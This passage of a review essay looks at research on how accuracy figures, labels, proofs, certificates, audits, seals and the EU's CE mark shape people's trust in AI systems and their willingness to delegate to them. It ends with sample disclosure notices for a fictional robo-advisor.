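Overconfidence and a wish to stay in control, which Erlei and colleagues suggest as reasons, are more plausible than risk aversion, which they also mention. A correct answer paid the same whoever gave it, so even a very cautious person should have preferred a 90% chance of 30 coins to a 55% chance. Effort may also have put people off, because they had to move the mouse over the systems to find the one good one among ten, for an expected gain of about 3.5 pence. Placing the good system at the top of the list would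 show how much this effort mattered.

The bad systems were also unrealistically bad. They were right only 15% of the time in a yes-or-no task, where a coin toss would be right half the time. If they had been as accurate as a coin toss, blind delegation would have paid even with six bad systems out of ten. The experiment shows that people can use quality information to avoid terrible systems, but they may find it harder to avoid mediocre ones.

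### An AI lie detector of known or unknown quality

A second experiment tested whether people rely less on a weak AI system when they know how weak it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people in the United States transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth.

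Participants guessed the identity of the person in each of five transcripts, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. The AI system was right in one, two or three of the five cases, and half of the groups learned this number before deciding. Participants earned a $3 bonus if their final guess was right for one randomly drawn transcript.

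| AI system right in | Switched, quality hidden | Switched, quality disclosed | Correct before and after, quality hidden | Correct before and after, quality disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | 30% → 25% | 25% → 25% |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | 40% → 38% | 42% → 44% |
| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | 37% → 48% | 36% → 46% |

When people didn't know how good each AI system was, they followed the worst one almost as often as the best. Disclosing each system's quality significantly reduced switching to the two weaker systems but made no significant difference for the best one.

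Participants' expectations explain this pattern. Those who did not know the AI system's quality thought on average that it had got just under three of the five right, whichever system they had. Disclosure showed that the two weaker systems were worse than people had thought, but only confirmed what they already believed about the best one.

The evidence that disclosure made people more accurate is weaker. With the worst system, people ended with about 25% of their answers correct whether or not they knew its quality. Bhattacharya and colleagues say that disclosure prevented harm, because accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points when the system's quality was hidden and hardly changed when it was disclosed. But the group with hidden quality had started higher, probably by chance, and so had further to fall. With the middle system, people who knew its quality ended with 44% correct, compared with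 38% for those who didn't, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The test also treats each person's five answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

People also used the best system too little. If they had always followed it, 60% of their answers would have been correct, but even those who knew how good it was reached only 46%. They rated their confidence in their own guesses at about 60 out of 100, although only 36% of those guesses were right. If they thought they were as good as the AI system, they had no reason to switch. The same overconfidence could explain why Erlei and colleagues' participants made so many decisions themselves when they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

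### Paying for a label

Unlike the previous two experiments, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would pay for information, using a privacy label and 610 participants. Participants could choose a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system personalise it, which raised its value to 35. Personalising it meant sharing data that might leak, and a leak would raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

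Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them. Nobody should have bid more than 15 coins, because the AI system's basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one.

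People who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had not bid 13.6. Users who knew that the risk was 30% bid 17.3, although their expected loss from a leak was only 9 coins (30% of 30). Such high bids could reflect strong demand for certainty, but both group averages are also close to 15, the middle of the permitted range, where people who are unsure what to bid may well end up. Bids were much the same in a comparison group where the risk was a random surcharge instead of a leak, so the high bids don't reflect a special concern for privacy. Repeating the experiment with a maximum bid of 60 coins would show whether the range influenced the bids.

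People who bought the label had about 3.8 times the odds of using the AI system in the second round compared with people who didn't. Some of this difference may be because people who were keen to use the system bid more for the label. But the random price also helped decide who got the label, so the label itself probably had some effect.

### What this means for proofs and certificates

Two of these three experiments disclosed figures about the quality of AI systems, and the third offered a label that participants knew to be perfectly reliable. None tested a proof, a professional credential, a certificate or an audit. With a real certificate, people usually have to work out what it implies about the quality of the advice.

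In the Bayesian benchmark, they would need to know β, which for a certificate is the share of bad systems that get certified. Suppose again that six systems in ten are bad, that every good system has the certificate and that people are right 55% of the time on their own. Delegating to a certified system then pays if certifiers approve fewer than about 58% of the bad systems. If they approve 10%, a certified system has an 87% chance of being good. If they approve all of them, the chance stays at 40% and the certificate is useless. A correct proof reduces β to zero for the property it covers, but not for anything outside the specification.

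Clients rarely know these numbers, so a certificate may not change their estimate of how often the adviser is right. That estimate seems to affect delegation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people who believed more strongly in an AI system's accuracy were more likely to delegate to it. In the lie-detection experiment, information had little effect when it confirmed what people already assumed. A proof that a bank's robo-advisor works may do no more than confirm what clients assume, and news that a competitor's robo-advisor had failed its audit might influence them more.

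The market experiment also suggests why the robo-advisor experiment may have missed an effect. In the market experiment, accuracy figures helped people choose better systems but did not make them delegate more. Tausch and colleagues gave each participant only one adviser, so nobody could choose a verified robo-advisor over an unverified one. If assurances mainly affect which adviser people pick, such an experiment would show no effect, even with real money at stake.

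Imaginary money could also hide an effect, because it gives people less reason to study a label. Differences in people's appetite for risk could hide one as well. The market experiment paid the same amount of real money for every correct answer, so every participant had a best choice, however cautious they were.

Real stakes could also change how people compare human and software advisers. In a lending game in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human agent, whereas participants in the robo-advisor study gave the human adviser slightly more. The tasks differ too much to attribute this difference to the stakes.

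None of these studies ran the same task with and without payment, so the effect of real money is unknown. A better test would offer participants several robo-advisors at once, some verified, some certified and some with no assurance, and make the verified ones more reliable at matching portfolios to clients. Half of the participants would earn a bonus for each suitable portfolio, and the rest would receive a fixed fee. If both groups preferred the verified robo-advisors, having a choice would matter more than the money. If only the bonus group did, experiments with imaginary investments would be a poor guide to how assurances affect delegation.

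## Explaining to the public what has been proved or audited

Accuracy figures helped people choose better AI systems in the market experiment, but a formal proof comes with a specification instead. The proof helps a client only if she, or someone who explains it to her, understands what the specification allows and forbids.

### Can people read a specification?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge whether every plan that followed a set of rules would win a game of capture the flag. Some participants came from a pool of volunteers and others from research groups that work on formal methods. They looked at the game on a grid, then read the rules for the blue team. To win, a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots.

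The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. For example, a rule can require a robot to stay out of one square for the first 20 steps and to reach another at some point. Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some with the symbols translated into English and some as decision trees. Each person judged 30 cases and earned $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer.

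On average, participants got 45% right. They could answer that the rules guarantee a win, that the rules allow a loss, or that no plan can satisfy the rules, so random guessing would have scored 33%. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with them were about as confident when wrong as when right.

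Most participants recognised good rules, but when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped there, when they should have looked for a losing one. Specialists can overlook a bad case too, as Tausch and colleagues did in the formula for their robo-advisor. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines misconceptions about a related logic among people trained in it, and Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed its data.

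Siu and colleagues caution against applying their result directly to real systems. Hosea Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules in the experiment were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system", but a bank's rule that "every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio" is shorter still, and most people could probably follow it. The English version in the experiment also translated the formula piece by piece without explaining its consequences. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to leave clients to judge a published specification themselves, but it doesn't show that a plain explanation would fail.

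Examples may work better than rules for explaining a specification. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people the specification alongside examples of what a system would do under it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and builds the specification from examples. The user labels sample behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable, and each label rules out every formula that conflicts with it.

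Suppose a bank is considering a limit of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% on shares for cautious clients. An experienced adviser accepts a sample portfolio with 15% in shares, which rules out the 10% limit, and rejects one with 25%, which rules out 30% and 40%. That leaves the 20% limit, which the bank can explain to clients by showing them the same two portfolios. The paper demonstrates its method with a simulated user, so it is still unclear how well real people would do.

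### Checking that a proof means what one meant

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, studied people who receive a verified result but can't read the formal language behind it. LeanSide is a program for university mathematics students. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, and AI models translate each step into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Beside each step, the student sees how LeanSide interpreted it and whether it passed the check.

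The analysis covers 23 sessions with students on a linear algebra course. (The paper counts 27 sessions but gives a reason for removing only two.) Students rated their confidence in each proof from 1 to 5 before submitting it. When a student had doubted a proof and LeanSide marked all of it as verified, the student's confidence rose only as they went through the steps and saw that each interpretation matched what they had meant. One student, whose confidence had been 2, reacted with "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising" and became more confident only after this check.

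The paper cites five students in support of this finding but gives no average ratings, and the study had no comparison group working without LeanSide. This is good evidence that the pattern exists among mathematics students, but not of how strong or common it is.

The students were right to check, because the translation sometimes changed the meaning of their steps. The paper's experts found such changes in 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often LeanSide had repaired a small slip without flagging it, so a student could see a green mark beside a step that was wrong as written. Students recognised most of the altered steps, but they paid more attention to error messages than to green marks and overlooked a few. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the same limit for robots that translate ordinary-language instructions into a specification. The robot's plan is correct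 only relative to that translation and to the model of what the robot can do.

Unlike these students, who had written the proofs and knew what they meant, a bank's client has never seen the specification. The bank could still give her something to check by applying the rule to her own answers: "You rated your risk tolerance at 3 out of 10, so we limit shares and cryptocurrencies to 20%. Your portfolio has 14%." If she thinks 20% is too much, she has found a problem that the proof could not reveal. No one has tested whether this would make clients more confident.

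Giving clients the proof itself would probably add little. Guo and colleagues invited the students to read the Lean code behind one of their steps. Twenty of the 23 said it was useful to know the code existed, but they learned nothing more they needed from reading it. One said, "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind". This trust is reasonable when other people can inspect the code, but a dishonest provider could get the same reaction by linking to any technical-looking document.

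### What buyers read into a seal

People misread seals long before they appeared on AI systems. In the late 1990s, American and Canadian accountants' institutes introduced WebTrust, a seal for online shops. Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust Assurances*, found an expectation gap among buyers, who took the seal as a promise of good products. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, cite another early study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the organisation behind a seal approved of the seller's business practices.

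A seal can help sell things even if buyers misunderstand it. *The effects of WebTrust assurance on consumers' web purchase decisions* reports an experiment in which the seal made people more willing to buy, especially when a large accounting firm had issued it. Removing the seal had a bigger effect than adding it, so a shop has a strong reason to keep displaying an expired seal. Misplaced trust can also harm buyers directly. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) quotes a warning that people who see a privacy seal may lower their guard and reveal more than they would on a site without one.

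Some issuers have earned distrust. Lins and colleagues describe a $200,000 fine that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on TRUSTe, which issues a well-known privacy seal, for letting more than 1,000 websites display the seal without adequate checks. The fine came to less than $200 per website, which does little to deter careless checking when providers usually spend between $2,500 and $75,000 a year on a seal.

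Lins and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 757 people on what happens when people doubt a seal. People became sceptical if they thought the seal didn't reflect how good the provider was, or that its issuer lacked honesty, knowledge or neutrality. Sceptical people mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected, partly because they suspected the provider of trying to manipulate them. A seal that people doubt can therefore hurt a provider, and studies that compare a respected seal with no seal are unlikely to detect this.

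### Colours and grades

A graded label carries more information than a seal that a product either has or lacks. In the traffic-light experiment, Pfeuffer told participants that the colour summed up how well a product met the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. She described each requirement but deliberately left out how well a product had to meet them to earn green and how the seven combined into one colour. She considers the objective criteria for deciding this not yet good enough.

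The colours influenced people anyway. That is useful if a competent body sets the grades, but an arbitrary grade might influence them just as much. Pfeuffer paired the labels with fictional products at random, so the products had no real quality for people's trust to match. Her experiment shows that people follow the grade, but not that their trust became better calibrated.

People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the labels, in both directions. Pfeuffer suggests that users may need some minimum knowledge to benefit from a label, but warns that ratings close to the bottom of the scale may have distorted this result. Short advertising slogans made no difference to trust, with or without a label.

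Pfeuffer calls for graded labels to be compulsory, and her results are a good argument for this. Participants treated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones, so if labels are voluntary, the maker of a red product does better by leaving the label off. Customers will then mostly see green labels and trust the worst products too much.

An overall grade also doesn't show what went into it. If a robo-advisor has a flawless proof about its portfolios but protects clients' data badly, an overall yellow reveals neither fact. Several of the 16 practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed had trouble interpreting such labels. One asked how the label weighted accuracy and power use in its overall grade. Another thought "robustness", which meant coping with corrupted images, meant that the model rarely hallucinates, a problem image classifiers don't have. Some didn't notice that the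 icons were colour-coded until they saw a second label.

If somebody who uses AI at work can misread "robustness", a bank client can just as easily misread "verified". The interviewees suggested, among other things, a second page that explains the measurements. They also wanted different amounts of detail, with managers and customers needing an overview and engineers needing the research paper.

The contents of a label can change what people care about. The interviewees hardly mentioned energy use when they described what they needed from AI, but discussed it readily once they saw it on the label. Similarly, if a bank prints "mathematically proven" in large type but never states that the proof doesn't cover fees, clients could focus on the proof and forget about the fees.

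### The CE marking on AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to display the CE mark, which already appears on toys and electrical goods. By displaying it, a provider declares that its system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. In those cases, the body's identification number follows the letters "CE". Few people are likely to know what the number or its absence means.

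The mark therefore gives people very little information. It has no grade, date or list of limits, and a self-assessed system carries the same two letters as one that an outside body has examined. The Act provides for a public database in which providers of most of the listed systems must describe the system's purpose and file their declaration, but people have to know about the database and look the system up. An expectation gap seems likely, because the letters look like official approval. People in the British survey of certifiers preferred a government institution to a company that vouches for itself, and they could easily mistake a company's own declaration for government certification.

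People also can't conclude much from a missing mark in late 2026. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. Even under the original timetable, most systems already on the market by the starting date don't need the mark until their design changes significantly. A robo-advisor may never need it, because the Act's list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. For now, a bank that wants to tell clients what has been checked has to write its own notice.

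### Three notices for one robo-advisor

The following notices are examples for FinBot, and the organisations, dates and results are fictional. The first is for a proof:

> If you rate your risk tolerance at 3 out of 10 or lower, FinBot will never recommend a portfolio with more than 20% in shares and cryptocurrencies. The Nordheim Institute confirmed a mathematical proof of this on 2 November 2026. The proof covers version 4.2, which you are using, and every possible set of answers to our questionnaire. It does not show that 20% is the right limit for you.

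The second is for a certificate:

> Brandt Certification inspected how we develop, test and update FinBot. On 12 October 2026, it certified that our procedures meet its standard for financial software. The certificate covers version 4.2 and expires on 11 October 2027. Brandt did not examine the portfolios that FinBot recommends.

The third is for an audit:

> Keller Auditors randomly picked 300 of the 5,000 clients we advised between January and June 2026 and reviewed FinBot's recommendations to them. They judged the recommendations suitable for 297 clients and too risky for three. We have contacted those three. Keller finished the review on 4 September 2026. It covers version 4.1 but not the current version, 4.2.

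Each notice names the subject of the check, the examiner, the date and the limits. The evidence for these four parts varies.

| Part of the notice | Evidence for including it | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | Guo and colleagues' students gained confidence by checking what each verified step meant | Whether bank clients understand a plain statement of what a proof covers |
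| Examiner | The certifier mattered most in Kahdan and colleagues' experiments, and large firms' WebTrust seals had more effect | Whether the examiner's name matters as much for a proof |
| Date and version | The frequency of certification had a moderate effect in Kahdan and colleagues' experiments | Whether clients notice a date or a version number |
| Limits | Buyers took web seals to cover things that nobody had checked | Whether stating a limit prevents this, and what it does to trust |

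As Carreira and colleagues recommend, the notice for the proof describes a consequence instead of using the term "formal verification." It names the one rule that the proof covers, because some users of the verified password manager thought the proof covered the whole product. The bank can say "never" only if the institute has checked the software as it actually runs, including how the computer rounds numbers.

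The certificate notice is the least informative of the three, and rewording it won't help, because the bank has no figure for how much its procedures improve the advice. Listing the standard's requirements would make the notice longer without answering the client's main question, whether the advice is any good.

The audit comes closest to answering it, because clients can compare its result with another adviser's. When participants in the lie-detection experiment learned how often an AI system had been right, they relied less on the weak systems. The words "externally audited" would give clients nothing to compare. The figure is still uncertain, because three unsuitable portfolios in a sample of 300 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.9%, or about 10 to 145 of 5,000 clients. Omitting this range keeps the notice short but is a real loss, and a linked page could supply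 it.

A bank with all three assurances could show all three notices, but they total about 170 words, and many clients would skip them. The bank could instead put one sentence from each beside the portfolio and link to the rest. It would need to test which sentences to choose. An inexpensive first test would show people one notice and then ask them whether FinBot could still lose them money, whether anyone had checked its advice to real clients, and whether the check applied to the current version.

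### Raising trust or calibrating it

A bank pays for an assurance partly to attract customers, so it may object that being candid about the assurance's limits will cancel that benefit. The evidence partly supports this objection. FinBot's certificate came with a warning and did not raise trust, while the label in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments had no warning and did raise trust. No one has tested whether the warning made the difference.

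The wording probably matters a lot. FinBot's clients read that the certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", which rules out almost everything a client would want from it. "Brandt did not examine the portfolios that FinBot recommends" is just as candid, but it specifies what was not checked, so the client can look for another assurance that covers it.

LeanSide sometimes accepted a step but warned that the student had skipped part of the reasoning, and explained what was missing. Some students even became more confident after reading these warnings, especially when they had already suspected a gap. A direct answer might similarly reassure a bank client who wonders whether the proof covers market losses, although she can't fill the gap herself as the students could.

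If disclosing a limit does reduce trust, the reason matters. Suppose clients trust a certified robo-advisor more only because they mistakenly think somebody has checked its advice. A notice that corrects them removes trust that the certificate never justified and that the bank isn't entitled to keep. The correction may also help the bank later, since people who expect too much of a system may trust it less once they see its errors.

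None of the three notices mentions that the bank paid the examiner, and whether they should is harder to judge. Lins and colleagues argue that people doubt issuers that depend financially on the companies they check, so mentioning the payment could make clients sceptical. But a client who learns of it from a newspaper may feel that the bank tried to manipulate her. No study described here compares these two reactions.

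Researchers can miss the value of a candid notice if they look only at average trust. Suppose people who know nothing about two robo-advisors, one good and one poor, rate their trust in each at 3.1 out of 5. A badge that reads "externally audited" raises both scores to 3.4. With candid notices, one reporting 297 suitable portfolios out of 300 and the other only 240, the scores become 3.5 and 2.5. The average is now 3.0, lower than with no notice, so researchers who compared only averages would favour the badge, even though only the candid notices help people choose the better adviser.

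Disclosing a limit can also mislead clients if only one adviser does it. A client who reads that FinBot's proof doesn't protect her from market losses may prefer a rival with no proof and no warning, even though she could lose money there just as easily. The notices above therefore mention only the limits of the check they describe. The warning that investments can lose value applies to every adviser, so regulators should require all advisers, human or software, to give it in the same words.
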